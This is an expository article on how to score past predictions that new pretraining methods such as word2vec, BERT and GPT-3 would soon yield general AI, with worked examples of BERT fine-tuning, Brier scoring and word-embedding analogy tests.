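# The track record of predictions that a new pretraining method will soon bring general AI

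## What pretraining is and what its advocates predicted

Pretraining means training a model on a large body of data before using it for any particular task. The model is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the function makes fewer errors. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start as pretrained models, and so do many systems that recognise images or control robots.

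Since 2013, researchers have presented one pretraining method after another as a step that would soon make AI general. These methods include word embeddings, BERT, contrastive vision learning, GPT-3 and world models. Their advocates did not all mean the same thing by "general", and understanding their predictions requires a rough idea of what each method does.

### Sorting film reviews with twenty labels

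Suppose a website's owners want to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Without pretraining, they would have to pay people to label thousands of reviews and train a network on those alone. The network would start from random weights, so it would have to learn everything from the labelled reviews, from which words express praise to how "not" changes the meaning of the word after it.

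BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned instead by filling gaps in text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Their program picked 15% of the positions in each passage at random. It put a blank in most of them and a random word in a tenth of them, and left another tenth unchanged, because real tasks contain no blanks. The network then had to name the original word at each of these positions from the words on both sides. It also had to tell whether one sentence really followed another in the source.

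Pretraining is self-supervised, which means the training targets come from the data and not from human labels. The hidden word is itself the correct answer, so pretraining can use large amounts of text that nobody has labeled.

Learning to predict words can help a model classify film reviews. Ruder's 2018 essay *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* gives the example of a sentence that begins "The service was poor, but the food was". To continue it with "delicious", a model has to learn that "but" signals a contrast, so the next adjective should be positive. A model that can do this reliably has learned much of what it needs to classify reviews before it is trained on any labelled ones.

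The next step is fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. The website adds a small output layer to BERT and trains the whole network on its labelled reviews. For a two-way choice, the larger version of BERT needs only 2,048 new weights in addition to its existing 340 million. Fine-tuning also takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, starting from the same pretrained model.

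Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, measured how few labels this takes. They trained networks on twenty labelled film reviews from IMDb. A network without pretraining got 43.27% of the test reviews wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller BERT got 18.40% wrong and the larger one 11.72%. With all 25,000 labels, the larger BERT got 4.51% wrong, so with only twenty, pretraining had closed about four fifths of the gap between the network without pretraining and the fully labelled result. Further pretraining BERT on unlabelled film reviews reduced the error with twenty labels to 6.50%.

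These figures come from an easy task and a tiny training set. The gain was much smaller when the model had to predict the number of stars, from one to five, in restaurant and shop reviews from the site Yelp. With 2,500 labels, the larger BERT had an error rate of 38.90%, against 50.80% without pretraining. Results from very small training sets are also erratic. *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP*, a 2019 overview by Ruder, says large pretrained models either work very well on such sets or don't work at all, depending on the random start.

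Sorting reviews is a downstream task for BERT, meaning one that people use or test the model on but did not pretrain it for. A model can be tested on such a task by fine-tuning it, but a linear probe is a stricter test. The tester freezes every weight in the pretrained network, feeds in a review and records the network's output, a list of numbers *h*. The tester then trains only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and labels the review favourable if the total, *w·h + b*, is above zero. Because this classifier can do little more than weigh up what *h* already contains, a good score is evidence that pretraining made favourable and unfavourable reviews easy to tell apart. A score after fine-tuning also reflects what the network learned from the labelled examples.

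Today's chatbots also go through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining that shapes a general model. It includes practice in following instructions and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes rewards for answers that people prefer and rewards for answers to mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. The Report counts fine-tuning as part of post-training, as does common usage, but fine-tuning in the narrow sense produces a specialist in one task, whereas post-training produces a better generalist. According to the Report, larger models and more pretraining data supplied most of the earlier gains, but post-training and extra computation at the time of use have supplied a growing share of recent ones. Crediting a new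 ability to pretraining therefore requires accounting for these other sources.

### Three levels of generality

Claims that a method will make AI "general" fall into three levels. At level one, a single pretrained model helps with many tasks, but someone has to fine-tune it for each. At level two, the model does new tasks with no change to its weights, either from instructions or from a few worked examples in its input (few-shot prompting). At level three, the model does most of the intellectual work that human experts do.

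The film website can test whether a model is at level two by giving it a task for which the site has no labels, such as marking every review that gives away the ending. A level-two model can start from the request alone, while a level-one model must first be fine-tuned on reviews that somebody has labelled.

A test for level three has to be broader, because the definition covers most expert work. One could repeatedly pick an expert at random, such as a tax lawyer or a bridge engineer, and have the model do that person's desk work for a month to a standard the employer would accept. A level-two model might do many parts of the job once somebody had spelled them out, some of them better than the expert. The choice is random because superhuman skill in one field, even in proving theorems, is not enough for level three.

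The border between the lower two levels is unclear in one case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples in its input or recognised one from its pretraining. Either counts as level two here, although the first would be more impressive.

By these levels, the vocabulary of 2018 looks modest. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) used "universal" to mean that their method worked across tasks with different kinds of documents and labels, used one architecture and one training process, and needed no hand-built features and no additional documents or labels from the field in question. They tested it on six text collections, all for classification. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) described "general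 purpose language representation models" that users would fine-tune on small tasks such as question answering. Both are level-one claims, as is the forecast in Ruder's 2018 essay that within a year people working on language would very likely be downloading pretrained language models instead of word embeddings.

Two years later, Brown and colleagues aimed higher, for level two. They wanted language systems that could someday mix and switch between tasks with the "fluidity and generality" of a person.

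Funding announcements from 2026 use the same word more broadly. Embo, a robotics start-up, announced $110 million of investment in November. *Introducing Embo* (Embo, 2026) calls world models "a path to general robots" and describes machines that work in unfamiliar surroundings without a demonstration of each task. This is a level-two claim applied to movement instead of language, and a robot could satisfy it without being able to draft a contract. The headline of *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) suggests level three, though the article is about another robotics company. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the start-up AMI Labs, clearly has level three in mind. In an interview with Brown University (2026), he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good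 path to human intelligence, without having reached it.

Readers cannot tell from the year alone which level a writer means. Eight years after BERT, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses "general-purpose" in the level-one sense, applying it to models that predict the structure of many classes of molecule because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Readers who confuse level one with level three may mistake such a description for hype or accept a promise of human-level intelligence too easily.

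### The five methods

The methods differ in what the network has to predict and in how much of the network people go on using.

| Method | Date | What the network predicts in training | What users keep afterwards | Main hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings (word2vec) | 2013 | Which words occur near one another | A fixed list of numbers for each word, as the first layer of a new network | Word meanings learned once from raw text would serve every language task |
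| BERT | 2018 | Hidden words, and whether one sentence follows another | The whole network, fine-tuned for each task | One model would be the starting point for all language understanding |
| Contrastive vision learning | About 2019–2021 | Which two images out of many are altered copies of one picture, or which caption belongs to which image | The part that turns an image into numbers, sometimes with a matching part for text | Machines would learn to see without hand-labelled images |
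| GPT-3 | 2020 | The next word | The whole network, weights unchanged; the user states the task in text | Models would take up new tasks as readily as people do, and more so with scale |
| World models | First examples 2018; main push since 2024 | How a scene will change, often after a given action | The predictor, for planning or as a simulator where robots practise | Machines would understand the physical world and go on to human-level intelligence |

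In language processing, each new method drew more of the finished system from pretraining. In a 2018 essay, Ruder compared word embeddings to a vision system that has learned only to detect edges and must still learn all higher-level features from labelled data. BERT supplied nearly all of the network, and users of GPT-3 did not need to train anything.

Contrastive learning is prediction only in a loose sense, because the network picks out a match rather than filling a gap. In *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data-protection regulator, Chatellier (2026) notes that the method is resource-intensive because it compares each item with a very large number of matching and non-matching ones.

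World models are the least settled of the five, and Chatellier reports that researchers still dispute the definition. Embo trains its model to predict video. AMI Labs argues on its website that much of what a camera records is unpredictable and that generating it in full works poorly. Its models instead predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore details such as the movement of leaves on a tree (Chatellier's example).

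Advocates of world models hope to address a doubt that early advocates of language models raised. Ruder argued for language models in 2018, but thought that most common-sense knowledge would be difficult to learn from text alone. LeCun says that AMI already has prototypes with "some level of common sense", in remarks on the website of the Singapore Economic Development Board, a government agency.

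### What rides on the predictions

Investors commit money long before anyone can check the claim. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that LeCun was in talks that valued his company at roughly $3.5 billion before it had launched. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that he later raised $1.03 billion, when the company was less than three months old.

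These predictions also affect careers. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records LeCun's advice to researchers, "Don't Work on LLMs", meaning large language models of the GPT kind. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he gives an investor in AMI his reason, answering "Absolutely no" to whether such models will lead to human-level intelligence. That is also a prediction, and it needs checking as much as the hopeful ones do. Students who took his advice will have spent their best years away from the main line of progress if he has underrated language models, and those who ignored it will have done so if he is right.

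Governments face the same two errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. A ministry that believes an inflated forecast about a new method is likely to act too early, writing rules or funding programmes for machines that do not arrive. A ministry that dismisses a sound forecast because it has grown tired of inflated ones is likely to wait too long.

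## How to turn a prediction into something that can be scored

As stated, most predictions about a new training method cannot be marked right or wrong. They appear in interviews, in the closing paragraphs of papers and in funding announcements, often without a date. Few researchers volunteer predictions that can be scored. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker report in *Betting on Bets* that they spent three years using a magazine column to ask AI researchers for scientific bets. Everybody approved of the idea, but almost nobody offered a bet. The three also offered ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz as bets, and nobody took the other side.

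Anyone who wants a track record therefore has to make scorable claims out of loose ones, without favouring either side. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect predictions by a fixed rule.
2. Go back to the speaker's own words.
3. Split each claim into an ability, a level of generality, a named method, a date and a degree of confidence.
4. Fix the test before looking at the result.
5. Judge outcome (whether the ability arrived by the predicted date) separately from attribution (whether it arrived through the named method).
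6. Record the early signals, meaning anything observable at the time that might have told a true prediction from a false one.
7. Score sceptics by the same rules.

### Collecting predictions

The purpose of collecting predictions is to find a base rate, which is how often predictions of the same kind have come true. Remembered predictions give a poor base rate because people remember the spectacular failures and hits. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for a grant-making foundation, found an example. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than fifty years, and only 27% expected them within twenty. Popular histories instead quote the optimism of a few founders of the field.

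A systematic search is a better way to collect predictions. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong used a written rule to convert each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. Just over a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the pattern was much the same among the 15 predictions that had already failed.

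Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' dates looked like everyone else's, is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong redid the comparison. He found that 54% of predictions from researchers working on artificial general intelligence were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% from futurists and 27% from other AI researchers. The correction did not change the finding that people tend to place AI about twenty years away.

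A systematic search for predictions can still be biased if the searchers know only one group of forecasters. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the same collection and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A base rate from published predictions will therefore probably make the field's judgement look worse than it was.

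Another safeguard is to choose forecasters for reasons unrelated to their success. Karnofsky (2022) asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*. These science-fiction writers had thought hard about technology and were not famous merely for having been right. Excluding ambiguous cases, Arb marked 44% of Asimov's predictions correct, 47% of Clarke's and 24% of Heinlein's. To score predictions about a pretraining method, a scorer might use the paper that introduced it, its makers' announcement and every dated forecast from talks and interviews over the next two years.

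### Returning to the speaker's words

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Writers still cite this as the classic failed forecast. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it, and the article is unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The denial could be self-serving, but we don't need to settle that, because Minsky had written under his own name in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also wrong, though much less absurd. The press did something similar to a 2015 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

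Context can also change how a claim should be read. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in handling rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser's reading is somewhat generous, since Simon's exceptions concern which jobs would still make economic sense for people, and his sentence about what machines could technically do has no exceptions. A scorer should record both readings.

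A forecaster's later explanations of a prediction deserve no more trust than headlines about it. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) counted only what a forecaster wrote at the time because, they note, people unconsciously edit their memories and recall having been right.

### Splitting the claim

Ruder's 2018 forecast about language processing splits easily into an ability (serving as the usual starting point for new systems, at level one), a method (pretrained language models), a date (within a year) and a confidence ("very likely"). Few forecasts are so complete. According to Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the main obstacle to scoring old forecasts of ten years or more is that their wording is often too imprecise to judge. Forecasters also rarely gave a probability.

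When people retell a prediction, they most often leave out how general the predicted AI was supposed to be. Muehlhauser concluded from sources of the time that the excitement during the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. Many people now remember the boom as a failed promise of thinking machines. Some expert systems did what was promised, and by 1986 one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. A scorer who files claims about expert systems under human-level AI would mark people wrong for something they never predicted.

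Vague wording also raises the hit rate. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models read machine-learning papers up to a cutoff date and propose ideas that researchers would take up in roughly the next three months. Another model judged whether later papers matched each idea. It also rated a sample of 832 forecasts, without seeing the outcomes, on how specific the problem, method and setting were and how testable the idea was. Later papers matched 39 of the 190 most specific forecasts (21%) and 58 of the 143 vaguest (41%).

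Li and colleagues do not claim that vagueness caused the difference. The vaguer forecasts came disproportionately from particular models and prompting methods, and the overall correlation was weak, at 0.17. The same model rated breadth and judged matches, so its errors could have affected both. But the direction is what one would expect, since a broad idea fits more papers. Two equally knowledgeable forecasters could have hit rates of 20% and 40% merely because one makes broader predictions.

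A vague prediction that comes true is weak evidence of foresight, and hit rates are comparable only between claims of similar precision. For example, "this method will answer exam questions without labelled examples by 2022" should earn more credit if it comes true than "this method will transform language processing". A claim that can be read two ways needs a score for each reading. If no possible result could count against a claim, it should be marked "unscorable". The record should also include the number of unscorable claims, because leaving them out hides how much of the optimism was untestable.

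### Fixing the test

A test has to name a measure, a threshold and a deadline, as the Gelato Bet between two vision researchers did in 2014. Vague attitudes can also become tests. Welty and colleagues' column included a proposed bet on whether machine learning will outgrow human labels, which replaced a common assumption with a quantity people could measure over time. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of them had an unambiguous answer.

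Old predictions lack such tests, so their scores depend heavily on the scorer's choices. Armstrong and colleagues divided the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each worked through the statements in a random order, making 531 assessments in total. They were told to count anything true by 2011, a two-year grace period, and to consider whether a statement would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999. They marked 27% true, 15% weakly true, and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest.

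A review Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct. The programmer Dan Luu, who scored a range of futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. These reviewers did not all mark the same list, so differences in strictness may explain only part of the gap. Even so, an accuracy figure means little without the marking rules, and forecasters should not mark their own work.

Markers should also work independently. In an earlier round of Li and colleagues' project, an expert checked the judging model's verdicts, reconsidered any disagreements after reading the model's reasons, and ended up endorsing 36 of its 40 matches. When eight people labelled pairs without seeing the verdicts, they confirmed an estimated 46% of the model's matches and often disagreed among themselves. The samples and instructions differed, but the drop is large enough to justify having markers record their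 verdicts before seeing any others.

### Outcome and attribution

Suppose someone predicted in 2018 that by the end of 2020 a new method, M, would let a film website find every review that gives away an ending, without any labelled reviews. Four results are possible.

| | Through method M | Through another method, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **By the end of 2020** | Right on outcome and attribution: M does it in 2019 | Right on outcome only: a rival method does it in 2019 |
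| **Later, or not yet** | Right on attribution only: M does it in 2023 | Wrong on both so far: a rival does it in 2023, or nobody has done it |

Different people need different halves of this verdict. A ministry preparing for the ability cares mainly about whether it arrives on time, but an investor in M also needs to know whether M produced it, because the investor can lose everything if the ability arrives on time through a rival.

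Attribution is harder to judge because successful systems combine many ingredients. The best evidence comes from removing the method and checking whether the ability disappears. Xie and colleagues did this for pretraining in an experiment with twenty labelled film reviews, running networks with and without it. Such a comparison may not exist for the largest chatbots. If it doesn't, a scorer has to record partial attribution and name the other ingredients, such as post-training.

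### Seven early signals

A list of right and wrong predictions is of little use for judging the next one unless it also includes what a careful observer could have known beforehand. Seven such signals are available for most pretraining methods.

| Early signal | What to look for | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the authors chose | A record on a standard test in the method's own paper | Authors can pick tests that suit their method |
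| Gain on tasks not used in development | Improvement on tasks that had no influence on the design | The new tasks may closely resemble the old ones |
| Fewer labelled examples needed | The same accuracy from a fraction of the labels | The result may still be a specialist in one task |
| Steady improvement with scale | Error that falls smoothly as computation, data or model size grows, often along a fitted formula called a scaling law | Lower error in pretraining need not bring the promised ability |
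| New tasks done without further training | Good results from instructions or a few examples | The training data may already contain the task |
| Performance on tests built to defeat shortcuts | Correct answers where superficial cues point the wrong way, as in a review that praises the actors and pans the film | Developers may later train on similar examples |
| Enthusiasm and money | Press coverage, downloads, citations and investment | These measure what people believe about a method |

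The scorer marks each signal "present", "absent" or "not tested" as of the day of the prediction. Later experiments don't count, however informative. This rule is hard to follow because the signals that turned out to matter look obvious in hindsight.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, is a good test of a scorer's honesty. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as machine use of language. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, because the organisers had built machines, knew the mathematics and had broken the problem into sensible parts. But the estimate was badly wrong. If a scorer called the organisers obviously naive, readers would learn to trust credentials and careful planning next time.

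### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics' predictions are scored the same way, with credit for being right early. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, much of which Armstrong and colleagues found prescient. Dreyfus predicted that the enthusiasm would fade, that good chess programs were still a long way off and that ambiguity in language would cause severe trouble. But he was wrong to write that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that in the long run intelligent machines would require something other than digital computers.

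Muehlhauser offers a more charitable reading, in which Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed with the symbolic techniques of the 1960s. On that reading, Dreyfus was largely correct, because later successes came from different techniques. The two readings differ over which method the prediction is about, so a scorer who doesn't specify the method can count Dreyfus as either right or wrong.

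Some sceptical arguments make no prediction that can be checked. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even a computer that behaved exactly like a person would not truly understand anything, so nothing a computer did could refute him. Armstrong and colleagues extracted testable claims from the surrounding discussion, such as that the symbol-manipulating programs of the day would not succeed. This is legitimate if the scorer labels the claims as extracted, since Searle might not have accepted them.

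A prediction that something will never happen can be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed. LeCun's claim that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence is an example, because it names a method and a level but no date. Its score should be "standing so far" until a language model reaches level three or another method gets there first. A sceptic who adds a date takes a bigger risk and deserves more credit for being right.

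### Forecasts of GPT-3 made in 2019

On 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, a commenter on an internet forum posted some guesses about a successor. The commenter scored them when GPT-3 appeared the next year. The guesses are short and dated, and their errors are instructive, although they are not claims about general AI.

The commenter gave no probabilities. The ones below are invented, to show how a Brier score works. This is the squared gap between a stated probability *p* and what happened, *o* (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* forecasts:

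Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Forecast about GPT-3 | What happened | Mark | Illustrative *p* | (*p* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It appears in 2020 | It did | Hit | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| The public does not know of it until 2021 | OpenAI published it in 2020 | Miss | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| It learns from about 400 GB of text | 570 GB of filtered web text, plus smaller collections | Hit, within a factor of two | 0.5 | 0.25 |
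| It also learns from pictures | Text only | Miss | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| It does not learn from audio or video | Text only | Hit | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| It has 100 billion to a trillion parameters (weights) | 175 billion | Hit | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| It makes pictures from text | It could not | Miss | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| It makes text from pictures | It could not | Miss | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Three other guesses can't be scored. The commenter expected translation at "70 per cent of human performance" but named no measure. No outcome could contradict the remark that other companies "may" release open versions earlier, and the guess on computing power was "No idea". The figure for text shows why the test has to be set in advance. Nobody had set a tolerance, and 400 is a hit if the tolerance is a factor of two but a miss if it is 20%.

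The squared gaps add up to 2.11, which gives a Brier score of 0.264 over eight forecasts, slightly worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every forecast. But the commenter was right about the year and the size of the model, which were hard to guess when GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion parameters. Three of the four misses come from one assumption, that OpenAI would put text and pictures into the same model and call it GPT-3. Counting that mistake only once, by keeping only the training-data forecast of the three, lowers the score to 0.232.

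The assumption had some basis. Press reports in early 2020 described an OpenAI project to train a system on images and text, and on 5 January 2021 the company announced DALL·E, a relative of GPT-3 that makes pictures from written descriptions. The ability did arrive, but in a different product from the one the commenter named. A forecast that OpenAI would announce such a model by the end of 2021 would have been correct. At the same probability of 0.6, its squared gap would have been 0.16 instead of 0.36, and the score over all eight forecasts would have been 0.239.

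Bundling does more damage when the whole forecast gets a single mark. If the commenter had written one sentence promising a model in 2020 with over 100 billion parameters that also made pictures, the whole forecast would have been marked false because of the pictures, even though the other two parts were true. A bundle can't be more probable than its least probable part, although adding detail tends to make a forecast sound better informed. The forecaster can avoid this by separating the ability from the product when making the forecast. A scorer can't do it afterwards, because anyone who picks the end of 2021 as the deadline after seeing DALL·E has chosen the test to fit the result.

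## Scoring the predictions made for word embeddings

The Google researchers who released word2vec in 2013 expected its word embeddings to become a standard component of language software. In May 2015, newspapers reported a much bolder prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who by then also worked at Google. He thought that a related idea, "thought vectors", could give machines common sense within a decade.

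### How word2vec learns

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents one word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, a way of learning these vectors. Skip-gram goes through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the neighbouring words. In "the king wore a golden crown", with a window of two words on each side, it uses "wore" to predict "the", "king", "a" and "golden".

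Predicting a neighbour outright is slow, because the program has to compare it with every other word in a vocabulary of perhaps a million. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with an easier problem called negative sampling. For each real pair, the program draws *k* words at random and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It adjusts the vectors to make this quantity as large as possible:

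log σ(*u*·*v*) + Σ E[log σ(−*uᵢ*·*v*)], with the sum running from *i* = 1 to *k*

- *v* is the vector of the centre word ("wore").
- *u* is the vector of the real neighbour ("king"). Every word has one vector for use as a centre word and another for use as a neighbour, and people usually keep only the centre-word vectors.
- *uᵢ* is the neighbour vector of the *i*-th random word.
- The dot product *u*·*v* multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.
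- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, here the probability that a pair is real.
- E is the average over random draws. Common words come up more often in these draws, though less often than their frequency in the text would imply.

Suppose *k* is 1, the real pair's dot product is 2, and the random pair's is −1. The total is log 0.88 + log 0.73, or about −0.44. If the random pair's dot product were 1, the total would fall to −1.44, so training pushes that dot product down. After many such adjustments, words with similar neighbours tend to have similar vectors.

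### King minus man plus woman

Word2vec became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and looks for the word whose vector is closest to the result. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

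Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but invented ones with two are enough to show the procedure:

king − man + woman = (6, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (6, 2)

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (6, 1) | 0.988 |
| queen | (5, 3) | 0.976 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.894 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 0.707 |

The word closest to king − man + woman is "king", because subtracting "man" and adding "woman" barely moves the vector. The program returns "queen" only because a rule excludes the three words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues disclosed this rule in both papers. But in the introduction to the paper on negative sampling, they wrote without qualification that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to "Paris" than to any other word vector.

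### A compressed table of word counts

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg) shows what this training computes. Suppose a text contains a million pairs of neighbouring words, with "king" as the centre word in 1,000 of them and "crown" as the neighbour in 500. By chance, the two would occur together 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 times, but they actually do so 50 times. If *k* is 5, the program also draws "crown" as a random partner for "king" about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times. The odds that a king–crown pair is real are therefore 50 to 2.5, or 20 to 1. Since σ(*x*) corresponds to odds of *eˣ*, the best dot product for this pair is log 20, or about 3.

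For any word *w* and neighbour *c*, the same reasoning gives:

*u*·*v* = log[#(*w*,*c*) × |*D*| / (#(*w*) × #(*c*))] − log *k*

Here #(*w*,*c*) is the number of times *w* and *c* occur together, #(*w*) and #(*c*) are their separate totals, and |*D*| is the number of pairs in the text. The first term is pointwise mutual information, a measure of association that language researchers already used widely.

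A table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and this value in each cell would have about 36 billion cells for Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words. Word2vec in effect factorizes this table, without writing it out, by finding two much smaller sets of vectors whose dot products approximate the cells. The dot products can match every cell exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions there are errors, which are smallest for frequent pairs.

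Levy and Goldberg also built word representations directly from counts of which words occur near each other, without neural training. These did better than word2vec on two word-similarity tests and one of two analogy tests. So word2vec's vectors contain a compressed record of information that older methods could largely extract too. They don't record word order, a limitation that Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged. For example, the word vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" add up to the same total.

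### The two forecasts

Mikolov and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they expected good word vectors to become "an important building block" for future applications in natural language processing. This modest claim falls below even level one, because it concerns a building block rather than a whole model. It was right on both outcome and attribution. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo, 2016) described the use of word vectors in the field as "now pervasive". However, the forecast earns little credit for foresight, because it had no date and word vectors were already useful in 2013.

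Hinton's claim covered whole sentences as well as words. BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) quotes a 2015 speech to the Royal Society in which he spoke of converting a sentence into "a vector that captures the meaning of the sentence". A thought vector therefore has to record whether a dog bit or was bitten. If a machine could store thoughts this way, it might also learn which thoughts tend to follow from others, and that would be a kind of reasoning.

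The dated prediction comes from an interview with the *Guardian*. Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015) reported on 22 May that, according to Hinton, thought vectors could give AI systems a human-like "common sense" within a decade. In that sentence, only "thought vectors" and "common sense" are in quotation marks, so the decade and the word "could" are the reporter's paraphrase. Digital Trends gave the date as "in the next few years". Android Authority also put quotation marks around a statement that Google was "on the brink" of algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. That statement reads more like a newspaper's summary than speech, so it may not be Hinton's own wording.

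For scoring, the ability is common sense, the method is thought vectors and the deadline is May 2025, the later of the reported dates. The level is at least two, because common sense is of little use to a machine that needs retraining for each new situation. Hinton did not give a probability or name a test.

### Why the analogy test misled

*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) calls analogies the "poster child" of word embeddings. Word vectors seemed to have captured part of the structure of knowledge if simple arithmetic could recover the relation between a country and its capital. But a program can score well on the analogy test without using that relation.

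In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the 14 kinds of analogy in Mikolov and colleagues' test without the rule against repeating a word from the question. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", the program adds the difference between "king" and "man" to "woman" and picks the closest word, which could now be "king" or "woman". In 93% of cases the closest word was the third word in the question ("woman" in this example), and in another 5% it was the second ("king"), so the arithmetic alone almost never found the right answer.

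Linzen then restored the rule and tried a method that skips the arithmetic. Given "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?", it returns the nearest neighbour of "dog" without using "banana" or "bananas". This got 70% of the plurals right. Subtracting the difference between "bananas" and "banana", which moves in the wrong direction, still got 45%. A plural is usually so close to its singular that almost any small step from the singular will find it.

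If each relation has a consistent direction, reversing the questions should not change accuracy, but accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. A state has many cities, so part of that drop is expected. Accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, although each country in that category has only one capital.

The arithmetic still improved accuracy. Across all categories, it got 60% right with one of Linzen's sets of vectors, 36 percentage points more than the nearest-neighbour method.

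Rogers and colleagues used a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. Accuracy was about 59% for inflections such as plurals, 26% for facts about the world and 8% for derived words such as "happiness" from "happy". The answers depended heavily on the example. The researchers asked for "remarry" ten times, each time illustrating the prefix "re-" with a different pair of verbs. Only the pair "apply" and "reapply" produced the right answer, while other pairs led to "fiancée", "eloped" or "marrying".

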